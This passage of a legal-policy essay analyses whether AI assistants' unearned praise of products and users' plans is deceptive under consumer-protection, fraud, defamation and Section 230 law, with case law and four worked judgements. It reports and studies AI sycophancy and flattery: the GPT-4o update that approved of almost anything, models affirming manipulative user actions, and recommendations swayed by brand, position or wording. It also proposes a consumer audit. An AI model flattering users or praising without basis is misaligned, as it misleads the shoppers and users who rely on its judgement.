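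The comparison with *Omnicare* is limited because that case concerned a securities statute that imposes liability without proof of intent, and a formal document that investors expect lawyers to have drafted with care. Kagan contrasted such documents with the "baseless, off-the-cuff judgments" of daily life. A company would say that chat replies are like those everyday judgments. A user who had specified a budget, a weight limit and a carpet type could answer that they had asked for a more considered judgment.

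Kagan also observed that a detailed opinion implies a closer investigation than a loose one. "The best machine under $100 for thick carpet" therefore implies more research than "excellent choice". But a speaker need not mention every fact on the other side. If six senior lawyers approve a practice and one junior lawyer doubts it, the company may state its opinion without reporting the doubt. By the same reasoning, an assistant's praise is not misleading just because it leaves out one bad review.

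Investors who sue must identify particular facts about the inquiry that the speaker did or did not make, which Kagan admitted was "no small task". This may sometimes be easier in a case against an assistant. If the company's records show that the assistant ran no search and opened no product page, its recommendation rested on what the model learned in training. The training data may include thousands of reviews, but it may also be three years out of date.

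Companies can easily reduce the risk. In Kagan's account, a speaker can reveal the basis of an opinion or make clear how tentative it is. Few shoppers would mistake an assistant's praise for a test report if it wrote, "I haven't compared this with other machines. I'm going by the manufacturer's page."

### Whether a model can mean it

Both *Omnicare* and the fraud rule on disinterested advisers make a speaker liable for stating an opinion the speaker does not hold. If the speaker behind an assistant's recommendation is the company, probably no one there has ever formed a view about the vacuum cleaner. Every recommendation would then be insincere, so the test could not distinguish good recommendations from bad ones.

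If the speaker is the model, a court would have to decide what it means for a model to hold an opinion. The most workable answer is probably that a model holds an opinion to the extent that it reaches the same verdict whatever the user seems to want to hear. In the charity experiment with AI and human advisers, for example, ChatGPT was far more generous when the researchers asked it directly than when it was advising someone. A person who did that would look tactful at best, but a model's inconsistency could also mean that it has no settled view and each answer is partly chance.

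*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) lists praise "beyond what is warranted" as a form of hallucination. It also cites work that describes hallucination as "bullshit", a term philosophers use for talk produced without regard for its truth. Fraud law already covers a seller who makes a statement without caring whether it is true. A person must have that indifference, but a manager who learns that the assistant praises everything and leaves it running might meet this requirement.

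A company might cite Li and colleagues' classification in its defence, because the FTC has proposed that hallucinations alone would not violate Section 5. That defence would be weak if the company had trained the model to please users, and weaker still if it had also measured the result.

Asking about sincerity is therefore most useful for establishing what the company knew. An investigator examining the assistant's own words will learn more by asking what they were based on.

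### What moves a model's recommendations

Researchers have found several influences on models' recommendations that have little to do with quality and require no payment.

Unpaid praise may reflect a product's brand. Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024), in *"Global is Good, Local is Bad?"*, found that language models associated global brands with favourable qualities and local brands with unfavourable ones. A model may also favour its own developer. Kran and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *DarkBench*, a set of 660 prompts for detecting manipulative behaviour, some of which ask the model to compare chatbots. Shi and colleagues point out that another language model judged the answers, and that the test does not show whether users notice the behaviour.

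Position also influences AI models' choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah et al., 2025) tested this in a mock online shop with randomly shuffled products. All the models favoured the top row, but they differed in which column they preferred. They also favoured products endorsed by the platform and penalised those tagged "sponsored".

Promotional wording also affects which products models recommend. In *Bias Beware*, Filandrianos and colleagues (2025) added sales techniques to product descriptions. Models recommended a product more often when its description included evidence that other people liked it, and less often when the description claimed scarcity or exclusivity.

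These experiments mostly measured which product a model chose, and a model that chooses well could still praise every product. Developers have also since replaced most of the models tested. An investigator can use the results to decide what to look for, but not to show that a particular shop's assistant has any of these faults.

### An audit anyone can run

The audit needs products of known quality, for example vacuum cleaners that an independent laboratory has tested. Half should be good and half poor for the purpose the user will describe, and the two halves should cost about the same. Before starting, the investigator should write down what counts as praise. Then:

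1. **Repeat the question.** Ask about each product several times, each time in a new conversation. In some versions the user is undecided, and in others the user is about to buy.
2. **Swap the brand names.** Keep the specifications and exchange the names.
3. **Reverse the order.** List the same products from last to first.
4. **Change the wording.** Replace the manufacturer's description with a plain one that contains the same facts.
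5. **Compare good products with poor ones.** Count how often the assistant praises each.
6. **Force a choice.** Offer one good and one poor product, and ask which to buy.

The order of a list doesn't affect how well a machine cleans, so a verdict that changes with the order is hard to defend. A familiar brand, though, may be fair evidence that spare parts are available and the warranty is reliable, and the company should have a chance to argue that. The argument is much less plausible if the brand outweighs a large difference in test results.

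An outsider can do most of this by pasting descriptions into the chat. Pasted text may not trigger the searches the live assistant would run, so the investigator should also ask about real products on the site and save any sources the assistant shows. People who do not know which products are good should score a sample of the answers by hand.

Asking about the same product repeatedly does not increase the number of products tested. Ten conversations about one vacuum cleaner show how stable the assistant's opinion of it is, but they are evidence about only that product.

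### What praise is worth: an invented example

Suppose an investigator tests 100 good vacuum cleaners and 100 poor ones. The assistant praises 95 of the good ones and 88 of the poor ones. A human reviewer of the same machines praises 80 of the good ones and 20 of the poor ones.

A shopper who picks one of the 200 at random has a 50 percent chance of getting a good machine. The assistant's praise barely improves on that. It praises 183 machines, of which 95 are good:

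95 ÷ (95 + 88) = 52%

The reviewer praises 100 machines, of which 80 are good:

80 ÷ (80 + 20) = 80%

| | Good machines praised | Poor machines praised | Chance that a praised machine is good | Chance that an unpraised machine is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 95% | 88% | 52% | 29% |
| Reviewer | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |

The assistant recognises more of the good machines than the reviewer does, and a company could truthfully advertise that it identifies 95 percent of them. Its praise is still nearly worthless because it praises the poor ones almost as often. Its silence is more informative, since the chance that a machine is good falls from 50 to 29 percent when the assistant withholds praise. But it withholds praise for only 17 machines out of 200, and a shopper who has seen only one answer cannot know that silence is rare.

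If only 30 percent of the machines on the market are good, praise from the assistant raises the chance that a machine is good to about 32 percent, and praise from the reviewer raises it to 63 percent.

With 100 machines in each half, the seven-point gap between 95 and 88 has a margin of error of about eight points, so the true gap could be anywhere from roughly −1 to 15 points. Even at the top of that range, the assistant's praise would raise the chance that a machine is good from 50 percent to only about 54 percent.

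What the audit proves depends on how shoppers understand the praise. If they think it means the machine is better than most, the praise was false for the 88 poor machines, whatever the assistant did beforehand. If they think it means the assistant selects on merit, the praise could be misleading even for the good machines, since the assistant would probably have given them the same compliment had they been poor.

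A company's best reply would be the result of the forced choice. If the assistant picks the good machine over the poor one nine times out of ten, it can tell them apart and is merely polite about both. Shoppers who ask it to choose would then get sound advice, but those who ask "Is this one any good?", as shoppers very often do, would not.

### When the user is the one receiving the praise

Assistants also praise what users have made or plan to do, calling a business plan "brilliant", a first novel "stunning", or a decision to quit a job "brave". This is sycophancy. The most famous case began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users found that the updated model approved of almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after releasing it.

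In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had been limiting flattery. The results of its automated tests and its trials with small groups of users looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model specifically measured sycophancy.

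According to Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a private lawsuit, OpenAI also wrote that the model had "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI may have chosen the word "disingenuous" loosely, but because it means insincere, it is very useful to a plaintiff who needs to prove that a model's opinions were not honest.

Experiments suggest that the problem extends well beyond one update. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more often than people did, including when users described manipulating or deceiving someone. The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Participants who received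 sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Warmth by itself can make a model less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals, and were more likely to confirm users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. A retailer that makes its shopping assistant friendlier may therefore make its recommendations worse, although the experiment did not involve shopping.

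One of the lawsuits against OpenAI cites a *Washington Post* analysis of 47,000 conversations in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no", according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. The ratio alone doesn't show how sycophantic ChatGPT was, because many of the "yes" answers may have been correct. To measure sycophancy, a researcher needs to know what the answer should have been, just as the vacuum cleaner audit needs machines of known quality.

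### The attorneys general's letter

In December 2025, 42 state and territorial Attorneys General wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs" (Attorneys General, 2025; Pennsylvania Attorney General, *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter*, 2025). They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, for example through overly flattering answers, and blamed developers for giving users' ratings too much influence in training.

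They classed such outputs as dark patterns, meaning designs that impair people's ability to choose for themselves. They warned the companies that allowing these outputs might break state laws on defective products and on unfair or deceptive practices. They asked the companies to commit by 16 January 2026 to 16 safeguards, including pre-release tests, permanent on-screen warnings, independent audits and the separation of revenue decisions from safety decisions. They also wanted companies to notify users who had received potentially harmful flattery.

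The letter's examples concern suicides, psychosis and the abuse of children, not shopping. But in a footnote, the Attorneys General defined a "delusional output" as one that is false or likely to mislead the user, which could include undeserved praise for a vacuum cleaner. The letter is only a warning, however, and its definition does not change what a state must prove in court.

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 under its law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The complaint repeatedly raises sycophancy, according to the news site ArcaMax. Florida alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to agree with users because longer conversations produce more data and make people more likely to buy a subscription. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that at least eight states were suing in October,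 and that their complaints describe chatbots that pretend to be agreeable and compassionate while preying on the vulnerable. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. California sued in November, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

In these cases, the states allege deception mainly in what OpenAI told the public about safety. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists Florida's requests to the court, including an order that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. California also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims. The states cite flattery as evidence that the product is dangerous and that OpenAI profits from it. A state could win on those grounds without any court deciding whether "Your plan is brilliant" is deceptive.

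### Why flattery is a harder case, and when it might succeed

Deception law developed around sales. A false compliment about a vacuum cleaner can lead someone to buy it, and a court can test the machine to see whether the compliment was true. Materiality is difficult to show when the compliment is about a poem, because the praise usually sells nothing, and the poet may be pleased and write another without suffering a loss that a court would recognise.

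People also expect some flattery. Friends praise bad poems, and few listeners take this as a literary judgement. Most participants in Shi and colleagues' study opposed manipulation once they recognised it as deceptive, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred it when it felt comforting or entertaining. A company could say that it was giving these users what they wanted. When no one has asked for an assessment, "What a lovely idea!" may also imply very little about the idea.

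Four circumstances would make a case easier.

The user may have asked for a judgement against a standard. For example, a student might paste in an essay with the marking scheme and ask what grade it would get. If the assistant replies "This is easily an A", it is making a prediction that a teacher could check and find false. A company that markets the assistant for schoolwork would need a basis for that prediction.

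If a company advertises "honest feedback" while training its model to maximise users' approval, a regulator can compare that promise with the training records without having to judge the quality of any user's essay. This is the FTC's theory of steering. The company would reply that it was aiming for helpfulness and produced flattery by accident, but that would be harder to believe if internal tests had already revealed the flattery.

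The praise may help to sell something. Suppose a self-publishing service's assistant tells every author that the manuscript is "ready for readers" and then offers a $2,000 printing package. The compliment is about the manuscript, but it also implies that buying the package makes sense. A shop's assistant does something similar when it congratulates a customer on the machine already in her basket. An investigator could submit good and terrible manuscripts and count how many the assistant praises, as with vacuum cleaners.

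Finally, flattery may keep people paying for the assistant itself. Cheng and colleagues found that participants wanted to use the sycophantic model again, which is some evidence that flattery affects a consumer's choice. But they measured only intention, and a plaintiff would still have to show that users stayed because they mistook the praise for an honest assessment, since some may have stayed because they enjoyed it.

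## Decide who answers for the praise, with four worked judgements

A shopper who buys a bad blender because an assistant praised it cannot sue the language model, which is not a legal person. The possible defendants are the shop that put the assistant on its website, the developer that built the model, and the manufacturer that gained the sale.

### When the words belong to the shop

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, and Air Canada refused the refund.

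Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a page or in a chat. The link did not help Air Canada, he found, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

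Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness, reasonable reliance and a loss, but no dishonesty.

A small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself poorly. It gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked and did not produce the contract terms it relied on. A shop would still find it hard to argue against the reasoning on responsibility, because it chose the assistant and put it under its own logo. If the shop licensed the model, it may have a claim against the developer, but that is not the customer's concern. Being responsible for what an assistant says is different from having misled someone, though. Air Canada's chatbot misstated a rule that anyone could look up, whereas a shop can be responsible for "a fantastic choice" even if the phrase misled no one.

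### When the words belong to the company that runs the assistant

In 2026, two German courts ruled on Google's AI-written search answers within a week of each other. In LG München I (2026), two Munich publishers objected to AI Overviews that associated them with scams. One overview began with "Yes", described a publisher as known for dubious business practices, and gave readers advice on what to do about it. The software had confused the publishers with other companies, and none of the linked pages made the connection.

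The Munich court held that the overviews were Google's own statements. Google had introduced the software and controlled its algorithms, and the software had evaluated its sources and produced claims that none of them contained. The court could order Google to stop without finding it at fault.

The court also considered opinions, which makes the ruling useful for judging praise. It classed the remark about dubious practices as an opinion, which German law normally protects even when groundless. The court banned the remark anyway because it rested on a false connection to another company, and gave it less protection because it came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. By that reasoning, a company could not easily defend "the best budget blender" as mere opinion if the assistant had based that praise on a motor the blender doesn't have.

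But the publishers were defending their reputations, and a compliment doesn't damage anyone's reputation in that way. The ruling is also interim, and Google has announced an appeal, according to ASIS International.

Four days later, in LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that people who asked Google for imitations of its perfumes got lists of cheaper ones, with links to the sellers. The court held that these answers were not Google's own content. It thought users would see them as a new format for search results, and found no sign that Google steered the content or took payment for mentions. The main issue was whether Google had used the company's trademarks in its own commercial communication, so the two rulings do not directly conflict.

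*KI Flash* (2026), a comparison by the law firm SKW Schwarz, concludes that an answer is more likely to count as the provider's own if it contains evaluations and goes beyond its sources. An assistant that lists five blenders with links is closer to the Berlin case, while one that names a winner in its own words is closer to the Munich case. The Berlin judges reasoned that users would not expect a search engine to favour its business partners. A hidden payment would therefore weaken Google's position considerably.

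When a shop licenses a model, the developer trains it and the shop writes its instructions, so both companies influence the model's answers. The shop is easier to hold responsible because the customer dealt with it directly. The developer would still be responsible for its own advertising, for example if it had told shops that its model recommends products on merit.

The manufacturer is not responsible for praise it neither paid for nor arranged, even if it profits from it. If it pays, the FTC's Endorsement Guides make it liable for misleading endorsements and for connections it fails to disclose. It would also be responsible for praise it printed on the box. It may still be responsible if another company writes or places the advertisement. Pemsel (2026) reports in *Trust is not enough* that Germany's Supreme Court has considered whether an appliance retailer is liable for unlawful advertisements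 that Google placed on another company's platform, and describes the ruling as tightening liability.

### How far a warning helps

The leading American case on warnings is *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. The law professor Eric Goldman describes it in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. A journalist named Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT falsely wrote that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling from the foundation. Walters sued for defamation and lost.

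According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), Georgia law required a statement that a reader could reasonably understand as describing actual facts. The court asked what a reasonable reader "in Riehl's position" would have concluded. Riehl had seen repeated warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong. AEI adds that ChatGPT had told him it could not open the link he gave it and had no information about the period when the complaint was filed. He sat on the foundation's board, doubted the answer, and established within 90 minutes that it was false.

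A company that relies on *Walters* to defend its assistant's praise will have trouble showing that a typical shopper was in Riehl's position. Most people who ask about a blender know nothing that would make them doubt the answer, and a line under the chat window about possible mistakes is much less specific than the warnings Riehl received. In an FTC case, it would also not be enough to show that one well-informed user wasn't misled by the praise.

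Google relied on *Walters* when Robert Starbuck, an activist, sued it for defamation over false accusations by its AI products. Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the suit in July 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She noted that the Georgia court ruled after the parties had gathered evidence about which warnings Riehl saw, whereas she had no such evidence about the people who read the statements about Starbuck. A company that wants to rely on a warning should therefore keep records of what the warning said, where it appeared on the screen and who saw it.

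The Munich court was less receptive. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker does not escape liability just because further research could disprove the statement. It added that the overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to treat them as unreliable.

### What somebody has to know

Section 5 does not require intent, because the FTC is trying to protect consumers, and an honest mistake can mislead them as badly as a lie. A regulator can therefore win a case without deciding whether a model can mean what it writes.

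To prove fraud, a plaintiff must show that a person had a guilty state of mind. In *Starbuck*, Judge Adams applied a similar rule from defamation law, under which a public figure must show that the individuals responsible for a publication knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth. Starbuck alleges that he wrote to Google's legal department before the statements he is suing over, and she accepted that such notices could help to prove this. In a case about praise, customer complaints, or an internal audit showing that the assistant praises everything, could also help to prove state of mind.

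Judge Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, went further in *Bouck v. Meta*, a suit by people who had lost money in a share scam advertised on Facebook and Instagram. Meta said that only software had reviewed the advertisements. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) reports that he would not let the company plead ignorance on the ground that it had left the review to software. He thought a jury could infer that Meta knew of the fraud, since the advertisements were "facially ridiculous". Tushnet objects that Meta did not know about these particular advertisements, and that the ruling penalises a company for having automated review instead of none.

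Even if other courts accept Seeborg's reasoning, it will rarely help someone who bought a blender, because "a great pick for you" doesn't look fraudulent at a glance the way a celebrity's offer of huge daily returns does.

### What a competitor has to show

Shoppers cannot sue under the Lanham Act. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2014), the Supreme Court limited false advertising claims to plaintiffs who have lost sales or reputation because of the deception. They need not compete directly with the defendant, so a blender manufacturer could sue a shop whose assistant misleadingly praised a rival's machine. The Berlin court, by contrast, rejected the perfume company's unfair competition claim because Google neither sold perfume nor took a share of the imitators' sales. The court distinguished this from an earlier case in which a hotel review site also sold bookings and so competed with the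 hotels.

The false statement must also appear in "commercial advertising or promotion", which courts generally expect to reach a good part of the market. A shop's AI assistant that praises the same blender to thousands of customers could meet that requirement. An unpaid general assistant is much less likely to meet it, because its developer is not promoting the blender.

A competitor may also struggle to get evidence. It can question the assistant, but it needs a court order to read other people's chats, and it has to connect those chats to the sales it lost.

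### Whether Section 230 gives immunity

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so Facebook is generally not liable for what its users post. But anyone who is responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information counts as a provider of it, so a company that helped write the words may lose the protection.

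*Bouck* is the closest case so far. Meta offers advertisers a tool that writes and varies their text. When a Reuters journalist asked it for an advertisement about 10 percent weekly returns, it added the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" In March 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to dismiss the suit under Section 230 because the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's software had generated some of the false statements. The same day, he dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a similar suit in which the plaintiffs alleged only that Meta's algorithms had spread the scammers' own advertisements.

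Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, reads *Bouck* as suggesting that Section 230 immunity may not cover new text that a model writes, as opposed to text it copies word for word. If so, Section 230 might protect an assistant that quotes a customer's review of a blender, but would not protect one that adds "It's a fantastic choice."

No higher court has confirmed this. Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June because, if Meta had made the false statements, a federal statute barred the plaintiffs from bringing what was really a securities claim under state law. Google's motion to dismiss *Starbuck* did not rely on Section 230. In the Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot*, Starbuck's lawyer wrote that no court had explicitly extended that section's immunity to AI output. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* makes the opposing argument, that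 neutral software only carries other people's information. That describes a ranking algorithm better than it describes an assistant that composes a recommendation.

A shop could also argue, less obviously, that the model's developer was the "someone else" who provided the words. The phrase "in whole or in part" makes this defence unpromising if the shop wrote the assistant's instructions, but no court appears to have decided the point.

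### Four judgements

These judgements apply American law. "Settled" means that courts have decided the point on very similar facts. "Likely" means that existing rules favour one side but nobody has applied them to an assistant's praise. "Untested" means that a court could reasonably decide either way.

| Praise | Result | Who answers | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shop's assistant calls a blender "a fantastic choice" | Lawful | The shop | Settled for a salesman, likely for an assistant |
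| An unpaid general assistant calls it "the best budget blender" after no comparison | Open | The company that runs the assistant | Untested |
| A general assistant earning an undisclosed commission calls it "a great pick for you" | Deceptive | That company and the seller paying the commission | Likely |
| An assistant praises a weak business plan, then offers a paid upgrade | Open | The company selling the upgrade | Untested |

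### "A fantastic choice"

A shopper on a kitchen shop's website tells the assistant that she is thinking of buying a $70 blender, and it replies, "That's a fantastic choice!" This is an opinion, close to a boast, and her message gives no standard for judging it. She knows she is talking to a shop about something it sells, and the shop has not advertised the assistant as impartial, so the usual reason for excusing sellers applies.

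A survey might find that some shoppers take the phrase to mean that the assistant has compared blenders, but many judges would decide from the words alone without considering the survey. Everyone expects a shop to profit from its sales, so that profit is not an undisclosed connection. Such a brief compliment also implies little about how the assistant arrived at it. The shop is responsible for the words, but they are probably lawful.

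The result would be different if she had asked whether the blender could crush ice. "Fantastic choice" would then mean that it could, which anyone could test.

A challenger would ask for the full conversation, the assistant's instructions and the shop's records of returned blenders. If those records showed a serious defect, the case would start to resemble the one about the hotel's "most desirable tenant". The shop would submit screenshots showing its logo above the chat, and a survey in which few people read the compliment as stating any fact.

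### "The best budget blender"

Another shopper asks a general assistant which cheap blender to buy. It calls one "the best budget blender" without running a search or opening a product page. "Best" is an opinion, but ranking a blender within a price range suggests that the assistant has considered others. The assistant neither has nor appears to have a stake in the sale. Its developer advertises it as a knowledgeable helper but doesn't promise product comparisons.

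The case therefore depends on what users take from the phrase. If a properly controlled survey found that a quarter of them believed the assistant had compared current models, a regulator could argue that this implied claim was false. There is no payment to disclose, although an investigator should check whether the manufacturer had planted text on the web for assistants to find. The Supreme Court's reasoning in *Omnicare* also helps the regulator, because an opinion can mislead if it implies an inquiry the speaker never made.

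The developer, which runs this assistant itself, could reply that the assistant's learning from reviews in training was a kind of comparison. It would also claim the strong free-speech protection that an American magazine has when it reviews a blender. The regulator might use the Munich court's argument that an algorithm's opinion does not express anyone's conviction, but an American court would not have to accept it.

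The developer would probably win if the regulator had only the assistant's words as evidence. The regulator would have a respectable case if it also had the survey and a log showing that the assistant hadn't looked anything up, and a stronger one if an audit then found that the assistant gives good and bad blenders the same praise. The developer's best evidence would be tests showing that its assistant usually picks well, and proof that users saw a specific warning, such as "I haven't checked current models."

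If the assistant had added "I compared the leading models", the developer would likely lose.

A shopper suing alone would have a harder time. She could argue that the developer owed her a duty of care as a user of its service, much as Air Canada owed one to Moffatt, but the amount at stake would be only the price of a cheap blender.

### "A great pick for you"

An assistant asks about a user's kitchen and budget, then recommends a blender as "a great pick for you". The company that runs the assistant earns 8 percent of the price if the user buys through its link, and it has not told the user about this commission.

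The sentence is an opinion, though "for you" ties it to whatever needs the user described. The user has no reason to think the assistant has a stake in the sale, because the technology company that owns it sells no blenders. If that company has promised that nobody pays to influence its answers, the case is close to LendEDU's. Even without such a promise, the FTC would say that users expect advice based on their needs.

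The FTC's case would be stronger if a survey found that many users thought nobody gained from the sale. Because the Endorsement Guides require disclosure of such a commission, the FTC would not have to show that the blender was bad. Section 230 would probably not help the company, because the case would concern its own failure to disclose its income.

This is the strongest of the four cases for a regulator. It is still only "likely", because the Guides do not have the force of law and the company could argue that they do not cover an answer written by software. That argument is weaker if a seller has agreed to pay for the resulting sales. The seller could be liable too, especially if its contract said nothing about disclosure.

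A clear notice beside the recommendation would probably reverse the result, provided that the commission had not decided which blender the assistant chose.

The FTC would ask for the contract, the commission rates for rival blenders and the assistant's instructions. It could also compare the assistant's answers with and without the paying brand. The company would try to show that the assistant recommends the same blender when no commission is available. That would answer a charge of steering, but not the failure to disclose. The company might also produce surveys suggesting that users expect free assistants to earn commissions, but these would help only if nearly all users expected it.

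A rival manufacturer has a better Lanham Act claim here than against the unpaid assistant, because a paid recommendation looks more like promotion. The rival would still have to prove that the praise misled buyers and that it lost sales as a result. To prove fraud, a buyer would need evidence that someone at the company knew the recommendations were dishonest, such as a message admitting that the blender was poor but that recommending it paid well.

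### The weak business plan

A user pastes in a plan for a juice bar. The plan leaves out rent and bases its sales forecast on a customer every 40 seconds. The assistant replies, "This is a really strong plan!" It then offers a $30 upgrade that will turn the plan into an investor presentation.

"Really strong" is an opinion, but the user had asked whether the plan was ready for investors, so the reply comes close to a yes. The assistant seemed to have no stake when it gave the compliment, but its next sentence revealed an obvious one. The company can argue that it made the offer openly, so the user could discount the praise. The user can answer that they could see the price but not any connection between it and the praise.

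Suppose the company advertises "honest feedback" and a survey finds that many users take the reply to mean the plan has no serious gaps. No outside party has paid for the praise, so the next question is whether it has any basis. An audit like the one for vacuum cleaners could test this, with experienced lenders deciding which plans are sound.

The company runs the assistant and sells the upgrade, so there is little doubt that it answers for the praise. It is less clear that the praise was material, because the user may have wanted the presentation whatever the assistant said about the plan. An experiment could test this by telling half the users that the assistant praises almost every plan.

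No ruling covers these facts, so this judgement is untested, and the company's records could change it to "likely deceptive". If they showed that the company kept a flattering version of the assistant because it sold more upgrades than a frank one, a regulator would have good evidence of materiality. They might also show that managers knew the praise was unreliable, which would help a user who sued for fraud. But the records could clear the company if they showed that the assistant offers the upgrade just as often after telling users that their plans need work.

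The company would cite the rest of the reply in its defence. If the assistant had pointed out the missing rent two lines below the compliment, a reasonable user would be unlikely to conclude that the plan was ready. The company could also rely on *Walters* if an accountant had already told the user that the forecast was impossible.

Even a user who won might recover only the $30. To recover savings lost in the juice bar, the user would have to prove that the compliment caused them to open it and that relying on an assistant for that decision was reasonable.

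## Decide whether assistants need a stricter standard than advertisements

Existing American law can probably deal with undisclosed commissions. The argument for a stricter standard is mostly about unpaid praise that has no basis, as when an assistant calls something "the best budget blender" without having looked at any blenders.

A stricter rule would also have to permit honest opinions. Suppose another assistant reads a dozen reviews, weighs them against what the user wants, and calls a machine the "best budget blender" although most testers rank it third. Many people would disagree, but the user got the considered judgement they asked for. A good rule would prohibit the baseless recommendation and permit this one, even though the wording is identical.

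Legislators and regulators have four main options:

- apply the present rule according to the role the speaker appears to play
- presume that an assistant's praise is a factual endorsement
- impose a duty of honesty or loyalty to the user
- ban unsupported superlatives, as China does in advertising.

### Applying the present rule by role

This option needs no new law. An AI assistant run by a shop could still defend its praise as ordinary sales talk, but an assistant that seems to have no stake would lose that defense, much as a disinterested adviser does in fraud law. The regulator would still have to prove that the praise implied a false claim.

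Ayres and Balkin (2024) make a good argument for this approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They write that people should not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI program in place of a person. If a human shopping adviser would be liable for implying that she had compared products when she hadn't, the company that replaced her with a language model should be liable too.

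Ayres and Balkin start from the fact that liability often depends on what a wrongdoer intended. AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a company might escape liability by having software make its statements. They propose two remedies. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does, or they could disregard intention and ask whether the people who designed, trained and deployed the program took reasonable care.

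This would change little in an FTC case, where intent does not matter, but it could greatly change a fraud case. The buyer might only have to show that a reasonable developer would have noticed that its assistant praises everything, instead of finding somebody at the company who knew the praise was worthless. Ayres and Balkin compare a model that makes false statements to a defectively designed product, and add that a warning does not excuse careless design.

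The proposal's examples are defamation and copyright, not sales talk. Applied to fraud, it would hold companies to a stricter standard than human advisers. An adviser who carelessly but honestly recommends a bad blender has not committed fraud, but under the proposal a company whose software did the same might have.

Others have since questioned whether the law should treat AI systems as having no intentions. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) cite experiments in which autonomous AI agents persisted in their goals and developed their own strategies. They propose factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the system a legal person. Their approach might matter for an agent that pursued a sale over several days, but it would probably make no difference when an assistant praises a blender once.

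Under the present rule, the disputed recommendation is not actionable, because the assistant did compare blenders. A regulator could act against the baseless recommendation only by paying for a survey and obtaining the company's logs, which few would do over a $40 machine.

### Presuming that praise is a factual endorsement

Under a presumption, "the best budget blender" would count as a claim that the assistant had grounds for the ranking, unless the company could show otherwise. The FTC already treats experts' opinions similarly. Companies would have to keep records of what their assistants consulted and test the assistants' recommendations before anyone complained.

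*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) makes the fullest case for holding AI to a higher standard than people. It first argues that the usual restraints on lying work poorly on software. Laws against deceit often require an intention to deceive, and concern for reputation may not restrain a model. A company that asks hundreds of employees to lie also risks a whistleblower, but it can run a program without their help.

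They also argue that high standards would have fewer drawbacks for AI than for people. Developers may eventually build systems that make fewer mistakes than experts and that nobody can instruct to lie. Inspectors can test a model before its release and read its conversations afterwards, which would be intolerable surveillance for a person. Society also has less reason to protect a machine's freedom to lie than a person's.

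Evans and colleagues would forbid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false and that an AI system of the day could have recognised as such, regardless of why the system made them. Their example is an AI sales assistant that tells customers its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. An evaluator could ask other AI sales assistants about the same hats. If almost all of them gave a more accurate answer or said they did not know, the claim was negligent. This test fails if every sales assistant has the same incentive to exaggerate. The evaluator might then have to build its own system for comparison.

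This standard is mainly for statements of fact, but it also addresses ambiguous superlatives. "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world" is true if "biggest" means tallest and false if it means largest in volume. The suggested method is to score the accuracy of each meaning and weight it by how likely listeners are to understand the sentence that way.

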